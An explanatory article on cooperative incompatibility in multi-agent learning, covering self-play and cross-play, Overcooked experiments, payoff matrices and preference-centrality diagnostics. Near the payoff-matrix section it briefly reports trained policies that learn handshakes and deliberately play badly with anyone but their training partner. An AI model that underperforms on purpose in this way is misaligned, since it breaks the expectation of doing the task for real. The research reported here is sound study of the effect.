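# Cooperative incompatibility in multi-agent learning

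## Shared rewards, partner populations and best responses

Cooperative incompatibility occurs when a machine-learned player does well with some partners but fails to cooperate with others, in games where all players receive the same reward. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. The problem arises when a program has to work with people, or with other developers' programs, that it did not train with. Its precise definition uses a few concepts from game theory. Much of the experimental work uses one simplified video game, Overcooked.

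### Games with one reward for everybody

Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to their own right or to their own left. If they make the same choice they pass, and if they make different choices they bump into each other. Give both of them 1 point for passing and 0 for a collision:

| | Partner keeps right | Partner keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep right | 1 | 0 |
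| Keep left | 0 | 1 |

This is a two-player common-payoff game. In a two-player game, player 1 picks an action $a_1$, player 2 picks an action $a_2$, and each player $i$ receives a reward $w_i(a_1,a_2)$. The game is common-payoff if $w_1(a_1,a_2) = w_2(a_1,a_2)$ for every pair of actions. Neither player can then gain at the other's expense, so conflicting interests cannot explain a bad result.

Shared reward also changes how a partner's mistakes affect an agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply, which would give it 3 points; if the human opponent blunders, the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff one, the agent assumes that the human will help to reach the best outcome, worth 8. If the human takes the other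 branch, both players get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. A program can therefore beat opponents at Go despite wrong assumptions about them, but the same kind of error about a partner directly lowers its score.

### Self-play, conventions and cross-play

The corridor game ends after one move. Most games of interest last for hundreds of moves, and a player needs a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what the player observes. (Li and colleagues call this a "strategy".) It is often convenient to treat a whole policy as a single move in a larger game. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of their work, does this explicitly. The payoff $w(i,j)$ is then the average total score when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$, which researchers estimate by running many games.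 Where the two seats in a game differ, they average over both seatings, so $w(i,j)$ equals $w(j,i)$.

The standard way to train a policy without data on its future partners is self-play, in which the learning program controls both players and adjusts them to raise their joint score. In two-player zero-sum games, self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker. In the corridor, it will find one of the two perfect solutions, and which one it finds depends on chance. Two training runs may therefore produce one policy that keeps right and another that keeps left. Each policy scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 when paired with each other.

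Keeping right is a convention: one of several equally workable ways to divide or order a task, which pays only if the partner follows it too. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give an example where the arbitrary conventions even look better than the sensible choice. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they pull the same one. With nothing to tell the levers apart, they can only guess, for an expected score of 0.1. Now let one lever pay 0.9 instead of 1. Guessing among the nine others yields about 0.11, whereas two strangers who both notice the odd lever score 0.9. Self-play goes for one of the nine all the same, because 1 is more than 0.9 and a player who trains with its own copy never has to guess. In the experiment, self-play agents reached the full point in training and then failed entirely with agents from separate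 runs. (Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, exploits the symmetries of a game to keep such arbitrary choices out of the policy.)

Testing policies with partners from separate training runs is called cross-play. Hu and colleagues measured it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. They trained twelve agents with one existing method, varying the network architecture and the random seed, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs. The private codes are easy to see in the logs. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run treated that hint as an instruction to play the second card.

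The self-play score did not reveal this. A variant of the same method, also trained to predict whether a card is playable, had practically the same self-play score, 24.09, but scored 17.65 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues came to regard a high cross-play score as a necessary condition for playing well with people, because they reasoned that agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are unlikely to work with anyone else. Cross-play is a weaker test than it may look, since all the partners still come from one method.

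### The best response to a partner, and to many

When the partner $p$ is known, the target is the best response to $p$, which is the policy $s$ with the highest $w(s,p)$. If the partner always keeps right in the corridor, the best response is to keep right too.

Usually the partner could be any of several. A partner population is a set of policies with a probability $\phi(p)$ for each, and the expected score of a policy $s$ with a partner from that population is

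$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\phi}\,[w(s,p)] = \sum_{p} \phi(p)\,w(s,p).$$

The best response to the population is the policy that makes this sum as large as possible.

The best response depends on the weights given to the partners as well as on who is in the population. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the people in the corridor keep right and the rest keep left. Then "keep right" has an expected score of $q$ and "keep left" has an expected score of $1-q$, so the best response switches at $q = 1/2$. Only the proportions of the two kinds of partner change, while each partner behaves as before.

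A policy can also react to what it observes. Suppose a third policy in the corridor is to stop, see whether the other person keeps left or right, and do the same. If the delay lowers the score by 0.2 points, this policy scores 0.8 with either kind of partner and is the best response whenever $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At $q = 0.9$, "keep right" does better, averaging 0.9, but it collides with one person in ten. Maximising the expected score can therefore select a policy that fails completely with a minority of partners, even when another policy gets past everyone with a slightly lower average score. Self-play would never have found the waiting policy, because two people who each wait for the other to move score nothing.

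Computing a best response to a fixed partner policy is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, because the partner's behaviour becomes part of the environment. Carroll and colleagues did this with a model of human play as the partner. For a population, the training program draws a partner according to $\phi$ at the start of each game. In practice the result is approximate, because a neural network may settle on a mediocre policy. Carroll and colleagues got their best results by starting in self-play and shifting gradually to the human model. Choosing $\phi$ is harder, since whoever trains the policy seldom knows which partners it will face, or how often.

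### Coordination with strangers

Two research problems deal with this ignorance. One is zero-shot coordination, in which designers separately build agents for the same cooperative game, without agreeing on anything beforehand, and the agents must then play together with no time to adjust their policies. Hu and colleagues, who set out the problem in 2020, give the example of cars from different manufacturers meeting in traffic.

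*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the challenge of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with many types of unfamiliar teammates without working out a team strategy in advance. In his 2010 slides for the paper, Stone contrasts this with a team that practises together or settles its plays in the locker room. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005.

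Hu and colleagues distinguish an ad hoc teammate, which typically learns about the others while playing with them, from a zero-shot agent, which arrives with a finished policy. They also require the zero-shot agent's partner to be designed for zero-shot play, which excludes ordinary people and agents trained by self-play. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) instead treats zero-shot coordination as the part of ad hoc teamwork that uses reinforcement learning, and mentions disagreement over how to formulate it. Li and colleagues use the term broadly, for coordination with a wide range of unseen partners, and this is the sense that matters for cooperative incompatibility.

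### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built the test environment, a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked, because they found that existing ones did not make coordination hard enough. Two cooks share a kitchen seen from above as a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put it on a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup they serve earns a shared reward of 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) states that if both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves. Test episodes last 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the pair served ten soups in that time.

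Five kitchen layouts have become standard, and they demand quite different things of a pair:

- *Cramped Room* is one small room with a single pot. Either cook can do every job, and most of the difficulty is staying out of the other's way.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts the cooks in separate kitchens with two pots between them that both can reach. The left cook has a short way to the serving counter and a long way to the onions. For the right cook it is the reverse. Each could work alone, but the pair does better if the right cook fills the pots and the left cook delivers.
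- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop with onions and serving counter in one corner and two pots in the opposite one. The cooks have to keep moving without blocking each other.
- *Forced Coordination* also separates the cooks. The left side has onions and dishes, the right side has pots and the serving counter, and neither cook can finish a soup alone. Collisions are impossible here. What counts is handing over the right item at the right time.
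- *Counter Circuit* is a larger loop around a long central counter. Carrying onions all the way round works, but slowly. Good pairs pass them across the counter, which requires a partner who picks them up on the other side.

Coordination Ring poses nearly the same problem as the corridor. Carroll and colleagues observed that, for any given part of the task, their self-play agents could usually handle clockwise or anticlockwise traffic, but seldom both. Human players had no fixed direction, and the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a human filled the bottom one, the agent stood idle, waiting for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot.

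### The human proxy

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so most Overcooked experiments include a model that stands in for a human player, which also comes from Carroll and colleagues. They recorded pairs of people playing each layout over the internet and discarded games that were incomplete or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per layout. They randomly split these games into two halves and trained a small neural network on each half by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the network learns to predict the action the human took in a given situation. They used one network as a training partner and kept the other, called the human proxy or $H_{Proxy}$, for testing.

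Agents trained by self-play did far worse with the proxy than with their own copies, and struggled even to match a network that merely imitated humans. An agent trained as a best response to the first human model did much better. Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that the human model helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. One reason is that an agent trained with a population of other learning agents, which should also be more robust, had the same trouble as the self-play agents.

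A study with 60 human participants found the same ordering, but less strongly. The agent trained with the human model did best in three layouts and about as well as the better of its rivals in the other two. Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap shrank because people work out an agent's odd habits and adapt to them, which the proxy cannot do. If they are right, scores with the proxy understate how well a rigid policy does with real people.

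The proxy also sometimes got stuck walking into its partner repeatedly, and needed a hand-written rule that makes it take a random action after three steps in the same position. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, most of the cloned models played clearly worse than an average human when paired with themselves, so results in those two kitchens are weaker evidence about people than results in the other three. Li and colleagues class the proxy as a "middle-level" partner for lack of good data, and also test with stronger agents. The training model and the proxy learned from the same small pool of recordings, so the training model is very probably closer to the proxy than to any real person.

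*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses these human recordings and the same five layouts. It uses 70 per cent of the games for training and 30 per cent for a separate test proxy, which therefore learns from five games in each of four layouts and three in Forced Coordination.

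## What cooperative incompatibility means and how a payoff matrix shows it

The five standard Overcooked kitchens serve only onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added two kitchens with tomatoes. Li and colleagues later took their motivating example from one of these, Distant Tomato, where a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. Tomatoes take many extra steps to fetch, so players score highest by cooking only onions.

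Yu and colleagues trained an agent there with fictitious co-play, which first collects a pool of self-play policies and earlier versions of each, then trains a new agent with partners from the pool. Every policy in the pool had converged on making onion soup, so the agent learned to fetch only onions. When a partner put tomatoes into a pot, the agent added onions, producing a mixed soup, which is worth nothing.

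With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes into pots, the onion agent averaged 15.6 points. Agents from two related methods did little better, at 20.1 and 23.3. The partner alone doesn't explain these low scores, because an agent whose training partners included some with their own preferences scored 277.9 with the same script. The onion agent also did much better, at 177.9, when the scripted partner spent half its time delivering soup. In the other new kitchen, Many Orders, the onion agent scored 282.6 with the tomato-only script, much closer to the 317.8 scored by the agent with more varied training. So the incompatibility depends on the kitchen as well as on the two players.

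The results with people were milder. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among the study's five layouts. In Distant Tomato, with people who preferred onions, the onion agent averaged 343.65 points, practically the same as the more broadly trained agent's 340.3. The onion agent wrongly added something to a pot with tomatoes in it 0.37 times per game, compared with 0.21 for the other agent. It never correctly added a tomato to such a pot, while the other agent did so 1.41 times per game. People in this part of the study were told to score as high as possible, and Yu and colleagues note that they may have adapted to the agent. The near-total failure was therefore found with a scripted partner, not with people, although a person who insisted on tomatoes would run into the same behaviour.

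### Why the best average can leave some partners with nothing

As in the corridor, the policy with the best average score can fail with a minority of partners. A small invented example shows how little the average may have to gain for this to happen. Suppose that some partners cook only onions and the rest only tomatoes. Policy O suits the onion cooks, policy T suits the tomato cooks, and policy M does something workable with either:

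| | Onion cook | Tomato cook |
|---|---|---|
| O | 100 | 10 |
| T | 10 | 100 |
| M | 60 | 60 |

If a share $p$ of the partners are onion cooks, the expected scores are

$$\bar w_O = 100p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 90p, \qquad \bar w_T = 100 - 90p, \qquad \bar w_M = 60.$$

O has a higher payoff than M when $10 + 90p > 60$, which means $p > 5/9$. T has a higher payoff than M when $p < 4/9$. Between these two values, M is the best response to the population.

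Replacing M with O gains 40 points with every onion cook and loses 50 with every tomato cook. At $p = 0.56$, O averages 60.4 points, 0.4 more than M, but 44 out of every 100 partners now get 10 points instead of 60.

Longer training or a larger network would not help the tomato cooks here, because O is the correct answer to the problem as posed. Maximising the worst score instead would select M for any mixture of partners. That has a price too: if nine in ten partners cook onions, M gives up 40 points with each of them. (A policy that first watches its partner, like the one that waits in the corridor, might avoid the choice.)

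### Three uses of the term

Li and colleagues have used "cooperative incompatibility" in three ways that do not cover the same cases. In the conference paper, the term describes something that happens during training. A method that optimises a fixed objective, such as the average score within a population, can raise overall performance without improving how well the policies in that population coordinate. The paper's abstract describes it slightly differently, as an inability to cooperate with certain policies in the population.

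Definition 4.3 in the journal version needs no training process at all. There, cooperative incompatibility occurs when a participant, who may be a person or a program, is "unable to align with certain specific partners". The journal version also has a separate test for learning algorithms, under the name "cooperative incompatibility in learning". An algorithm has this problem if its newest policy is not the best partner for every other policy in the population. (In the notation of the paper, the new policy's preference centrality is then above 0.)

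The cooks from the example show how the three differ. Suppose O is an onion cook and T is a tomato cook, so they score 10 points together. Add a second onion policy, O′, which scores 100 with O and 12 with T. Both O and T now do better with O′ than with each other, though T gains only 2 points, so the learning test detects no incompatibility. Under Definition 4.3 there is an obvious incompatibility, because O′ and T get almost nothing done together.

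In the next example, M joins a population of O, O′ and T. T does best with M, but O and O′ do best with each other, so M fails the learning test. Yet M is the only one of the four that works tolerably with every agent.

The conference wording differs from both. Suppose every pair in a population scores 60, and further training lifts one pair to 90. The overall average has risen and the other pairs coordinate no better than before, but no pair fails. Conversely, O may meet its first tomato cook long after training has ended. That is an incompatibility by Definition 4.3, even though it involves no training average.

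Li and colleagues' main example from an actual training process is maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), another method that trains an agent with a varied pool of partners. In Overcooked, the mean reward under MEP kept rising, but after a while many policies scored higher with certain earlier policies than with the new ones. MEP therefore fails the learning test, but that alone does not show that any two of its policies were unable to cooperate. The test depends only on which partner is best, so a lead of 2 points counts as much as a lead of 100.

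Definition 4.3 comes closest to describing the problem someone would have when playing with a finished policy. However, it gives no threshold for "align", and read literally it also covers a player who cannot work with anyone. To exclude that case, the definition must also require that the policy does well with other partners. Even then, a low score may have a cause other than incompatibility.

### Low skill, conflicting interests and unfamiliar situations

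Low skill is the easiest alternative to rule out, because an incompetent policy does badly with every partner. Agents built on large language models showed both kinds of failure in Cat & Dog, a game used by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. One player sees a cat or a dog, and the other must guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also quit for a small reward, 1 point for the first player and 0.5 for the second.

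Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat and did well with another copy of itself. But GPT-5.2, as the partner that had to guess, took the light to mean a dog. Each model's reasoning justified its own reading as the natural one. This meets the full definition of cooperative incompatibility because both policies make sense and both players receive the same reward.

Some other models, including Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so the signal carried no information. If cats and dogs are equally common, no partner can average more than the 0.5 points earned by quitting, which means the problem is the policy rather than the pairing.

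A strong model is not necessarily a good partner here. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think chose to remove the wall, which is the best option without an agreed code. Hayler and colleagues found that, among newer models, more reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Players in a common-payoff game should have no conflict of interest, but the tomato cook is a borderline case. Yu and colleagues model such a partner as maximising a private reward function that the agent cannot see, so in their formal model the two players no longer want the same thing. They still measure performance by the shared game score, however. A better-suited agent scored 277.9 points with the same partner that held the others to about 20, so the partner's taste did not prevent a high shared score. If a partner were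 actively trying to keep the score down, no policy could do well with them, and blaming the agent would be misleading.

Failures caused by unfamiliar situations are much harder to tell apart from failures caused by incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a variant of Cat & Dog called the Button Game. The first player presses any one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two bulbs depending on the animal. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so the players have no code to agree on. Players from ten pairs trained in self-play still succeeded with their own partners and failed with the others, because each guesser had learned what a few bulbs meant and had no sensible response to the rest. A guesser trained with a partner who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

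The same thing happens in Overcooked. In self-play, a policy encounters situations created by two players who have adapted to each other, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that a new partner changes the distribution of those situations. Gessler and colleagues manually tested agents from the original Overcooked release. When the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had the skills they needed to continue.

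Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the incompatibility comes from unfamiliar situations. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that started from varied positions, which they collected from games between different agents. No two policies trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. The varied starting positions reduced the average gap between self-play and cross-play scores from 61 to 8 points in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring.

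In Forced Coordination, then, the apparent disagreement about how to share the work was almost entirely a lack of practice in unusual positions. The remaining gap in the other two kitchens may come from conventions, or from positions that the procedure did not cover. To check a particular failure, one can pair the policy with a copy of itself and start them in the position where it got stuck. If they also get stuck, the original partner's convention is not the reason.

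### Reading a payoff matrix

Most of these distinctions start from a payoff matrix, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average score $w(i,j)$ of policy $i$ with policy $j$. Here is one for two onion policies, two tomato policies and M. For simplicity, policies of the same kind work perfectly together:

| | O | O′ | T | T′ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
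| O′ | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| T | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| T′ | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| M | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The diagonal entries are self-play scores, which average 92, and the off-diagonal entries are cross-play scores, which average 48. A large gap between the two averages means that policies do worse with others than with themselves, but it does not show which pairs fail.

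The blocks in the matrix show the incompatibility. O and O′ form a square of high scores, as do T and T′, and the entries between the two squares are all 10. A matrix with 48 in every off-diagonal entry would have the same averages, but it would describe policies that cooperate moderately well with every partner. In a matrix from an experiment, the policies are usually listed in the order they were trained, so the blocks only become visible after sorting the rows and columns.

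*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) uses a criterion from earlier work by Charakorn and colleagues, under which two policies are compatible if they score at least as much together as in self-play. This is strict, since a loss of even one point makes them incompatible. M would not be compatible with O, because O scores 100 with itself and 60 with M.

A row's average depends on which other policies are in the matrix. O averages 45 with the four other policies and M averages 60. In a matrix of eight onion policies, two tomato policies and M, the same O would average 78 with its ten partners, and M would still average 60. This is the effect of $p$ again, but here the experimenter sets $p$, often unintentionally, by choosing which policies to test.

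The worst entry in a row does not depend on these proportions. For O it is 10 as soon as there is a single tomato policy. But a low score may also mean that the partner is bad or the kitchen difficult. A fairer measure is the regret, which is the difference between a policy's score with partner $j$ and the best score that any policy can reach with that partner:

$$r(i,j) = \max_s w(s,j) - w(i,j).$$

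O has a regret of 90 with the tomato cooks, and M has a regret of 40 with either kind of cook. In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers use the best one found so far, which gives a lower bound on the true regret.

Yu and colleagues' tests with scripted partners show that a higher score can come with higher regret. In Counter Circuit, the fictitious co-play agent scored 57.0 with a partner who keeps leaving dishes on the counters. The best agent in the comparison scored 78.5, so the regret is at least 21.5 points. In Distant Tomato, the onion agent scored 177.9 with the tomato cook who also delivers, but the best agent scored 234.6, so the regret is at least 56.7 points.

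Averaging scores over starting positions can also hide a failure, since an average of 60 could mean 60 in each position or 100 in one and 20 in the other. In Asymmetric Advantages, the fictitious co-play agent averaged 282.8 points with the model of human play when it started in one kitchen and 203.8 when it started in the other. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 161.3 and 161.0 from the two positions. The gap in Asymmetric Advantages may not be the agent's fault, because the positions offer different jobs and the human model may be better at one of them.

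Then there is chance. Hayler and colleagues played ten games for each cell of their Cat & Dog matrix. Take a pair that always relies on the light and guesses right half the time. Its scores are $+10$ and $-10$, with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the average of ten games has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. A cell for this pair could easily show 5 points, as much as the safe option pays. With 500 games per cell, the number that Gessler and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 0.45. (Chance matters less for pairs like Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, if both keep to their opposite codes.)

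Sampling error distorts the lowest entries in the matrix most. Ten policies make 45 different pairs, and even if all the pairs were equally good, the lowest of the 45 measured scores would typically fall about two standard errors below the true value by chance. Anyone who suspects that a pair has failed should replay it with fresh games before drawing conclusions.

Playing more games per cell does not reduce the differences between training runs. In Counter Circuit, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents averaged 59 points in cross-play with a standard deviation of 57, because most pairs did badly or failed completely while the rest did better. Another ten training runs could give a noticeably different average.

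A payoff matrix can only show failures between the policies in it. In Cramped Room, the agents of Gessler and colleagues scored 259 in self-play and 257 in cross-play, so this measure shows no problem. But in the same kitchen, a few misplaced plates stopped the agents from the original release. Since runs of one method may all play alike, researchers usually report cross-play between different algorithms as well.

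A set of policies can look more varied than it is. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which teammates head for the corners of a grid. If four policies each go to a different corner, their self-play scores add up to 36 and their cross-play scores add up to 48. If two policies go to one corner and two go to another, both sums are 40. Higher self-play and lower cross-play scores suggest more variety, so the second set looks more varied even though it covers only half the corners.

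Low entries in a payoff matrix may be deliberate, because some methods produce a varied set of partners by training policies to score badly with each other. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* reports that such policies can learn handshakes and self-sabotage. They use a characteristic behaviour to recognise the partner they trained with, and play badly on purpose with anyone else. Their matrix then has high scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere, even though the policies don't follow conventions that a person would recognise as different ways to do the task.

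### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured the gap between partners who trained together and partners who did not. Their paper, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), came out six years before the term "cooperative incompatibility" appeared. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. In their joint policy correlation matrix, each row is a player 1 policy, each column is a player 2 policy, and each entry is the sum of both players' rewards, averaged over 100 games. Pairs from the same run are on the diagonal.

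If $\bar D$ is the average of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average of everything else, the average proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

For agents that learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment, Lanctot and colleagues measured the following:

| Game and map | $\bar D$ | $\bar O$ | $R_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 |
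| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.625 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 |

The two averages printed for small3 give 0.607, not 0.625, so one of the three numbers must be slightly off. On the largest laser tag map, a pair of agents from separate runs lost more than 70 per cent of the reward, even though all the agents had learned the same way. The loss grew with map size, which Lanctot and colleagues link to how little of a large map each player can see.

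These results are weaker evidence about cooperation than they may seem. In laser tag, a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, so their interests are at least partly opposed. A drop in the summed reward means that the players made fewer successful tags in total, which is a sign of overfitting to a familiar opponent. That problem is related to cooperative incompatibility, but it is not a failure to cooperate. Pathfind is the only game in the table that clearly has a common payoff, since both players receive a point when both have reached their destinations, and its loss was about 2 per cent. Lanctot and colleagues suppose that gathering and pathfind show no real loss because they require no coordination.

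The same formula gives large values when a shared-reward game does require coordination. The loss is 0.89 for Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents and 0.27 for the variant that also learned to predict playable cards. In Overcooked, the loss for Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents is 0.64 in Counter Circuit and less than 0.01 in Cramped Room.

Because the measure is a ratio, it can be compared across games with different scoring, but it only makes sense if the rewards cannot be negative. It would be useless for Cat & Dog, where an average can be zero or below. For games with unequal roles, Lanctot and colleagues recommend a separate loss for each player. The number of combinations of policies also grows quickly with the number of players. Five training runs of a four-player game give $5^4 = 625$ combinations, and only five of these consist of policies that trained together.

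A smaller loss need not mean better play either. Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents as approximate best responses to mixtures of other policies. On the small3 laser tag map, this raised the average score with strangers from 9.06 to 23.45 and cut the loss to 0.082. In pathfind, the loss fell slightly below zero, but the new agents scored lower than the independent learners both with their training partners (about 90 points, compared with 109) and with strangers (about 91, compared with 106).

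## Preference graphs and preference centrality

A payoff matrix becomes harder to read as a training method adds policies. Fifty policies make 1,225 different pairs. For training, Li and colleagues mainly want to know whether each new policy gives the existing ones a better partner than they had. To check this, they turn the matrix into a graph, discard most of its edges and count the rest.

### From the payoff matrix to the preference graph

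In a game graph, every policy is a node. A directed edge runs from each policy $i$ to each policy $j$ with weight $w(i,j)$, the average score of $i$ with $j$. Each node also has a loop to itself, weighted by its self-play score. Li and colleagues call the underlying object a graphic-form game and allow human players as nodes alongside neural networks. The game graph contains the same numbers as the payoff matrix.

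The preference graph keeps only one outgoing edge per policy. For each $i$, delete the loop and every outgoing edge except the one with the highest weight. Policy $i$ then points to

$$b(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i} w(i,j),$$

which is the other policy it scores highest with. ("Preference" is only a label here, since the policies don't choose their partners.) If the loops stayed in, most policies trained in self-play would point to themselves, and the graph would say little about cooperation with others.

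Preference centrality measures how many policies point to a given one. If $I_i$ is the number of edges that point to policy $i$, and $n$ is the number of policies, then

$$\eta(i) = 1 - \frac{I_i}{n-1}.$$

At most $n-1$ policies can point to $i$, so $\eta(i) = 0$ means that all the others do best with $i$, and $\eta(i) = 1$ means that none of them do. Low values are good, whereas a high centrality normally marks an important node. The general definition allows any measure of a node's importance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but Li and colleagues mainly use the count of incoming edges. For teams of more than two, *HOLA-Drone* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses edges that join whole teams and reverses the scale so that 1 is best.

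A training process can be followed by drawing a separate graph for each generation. With policies numbered in the order they were made, the sub-preference graph for generation $i$ contains only policies 1 to $i$, and each points to its best partner among them. Deleting the later policies from the final graph does not give the same result, because a policy that points to a deleted one in the final graph points to an earlier one in the sub-preference graph.

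The preference centrality matrix is a triangular table with one row of $\eta$ values for each generation. Its diagonal contains the value of each policy when it joined. A training method passes Li and colleagues' test for cooperative incompatibility in learning only if every diagonal entry is 0.

An older policy points to a newcomer only if it scores higher with the newcomer than with any previous partner. The newcomer's $\eta$ is therefore the share of older policies that score at least as high with a previous partner. This matches the method's stated aim of raising the upper bound of what the other policies can achieve within the population.

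### Two training processes

Suppose that a training method makes four policies in sequence, with these invented scores:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 20 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 30 |

Training looks successful by average score. Policy 2 joins with an average, including self-play, of $(10+12)/2 = 11$, policy 3 with 12.3, and policy 4 with 13.4.

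In the preference graphs, by contrast, two policies on their own must point to each other, so both have $\eta = 0$. When policy 3 is added, policy 1 scores 8 with it but 10 with policy 2, and policy 2 scores 9 with it but 10 with policy 1. Policies 1 and 2 therefore still point to each other, so policy 3 has no incoming edges and $\eta(3) = 1$.

The same happens to policy 4. Policies 1 and 2 still do best with each other, and policy 3 scores 8.5 with the newcomer but 9 with policy 2. The full preference centrality matrix is:

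| Population | $\eta(1)$ | $\eta(2)$ | $\eta(3)$ | $\eta(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 1–3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1–4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

In the last row, policy 3 improves from 1 to 0.67 because policy 4 does best with it. Policy 2 gets worse, from 0 to 0.33, because it still has two incoming edges but could now have three.

The rising averages in this example come entirely from the self-play scores. Without them, the newcomers' averages fall from 10 to 8.5 and then to 7.8. The fall for the third policy is unavoidable if policies 1 and 2 both score less with it than with each other, because its average with them must then be lower than their joint score.

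Li and colleagues write in the caption of their four-policy illustration that policies 3 and 4 both join with $\eta = 1$ "despite an increase in the mean of rewards with all others". If $w(i,j) = w(j,i)$, that cannot be true of policy 3's average reward with the other two, so the mean must include self-play or cover something other than the new policy's own scores.

The next example keeps the same order of pairs, but the scores rise steadily: $w(1,2)=10$, $w(1,3)=11$, $w(2,3)=12$, $w(1,4)=13$, $w(2,4)=14$ and $w(3,4)=15$. Self-play scores can take any value because they don't affect the graph.

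| Population | $\eta(1)$ | $\eta(2)$ | $\eta(3)$ | $\eta(4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 1–3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Each new policy scores higher with every older policy than any earlier partner did, so every diagonal entry is 0. Policy 1, for example, scores 10 with its first partner, then 11 with policy 3 and 13 with policy 4. Li and colleagues regard this pattern as the ideal. The older policies end up with high values only because a better partner has replaced them.

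### The diagnosis of maximum entropy training

Li and colleagues used these tools on maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), their main example of a method that fails the test. They took policies from successive stages of one training process in Overcooked, paired them with each other, and displayed the payoff and preference centrality matrices as heat maps. In the preference centrality map, a darker cell means a lower $\eta$, and therefore a policy with which more of the others do best. If each new policy became the preferred partner, the dark cells would lie along the diagonal.

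For MEP, they did so only up to a certain point in training. After that, many policies did best with particular older policies instead, although the mean reward kept rising.

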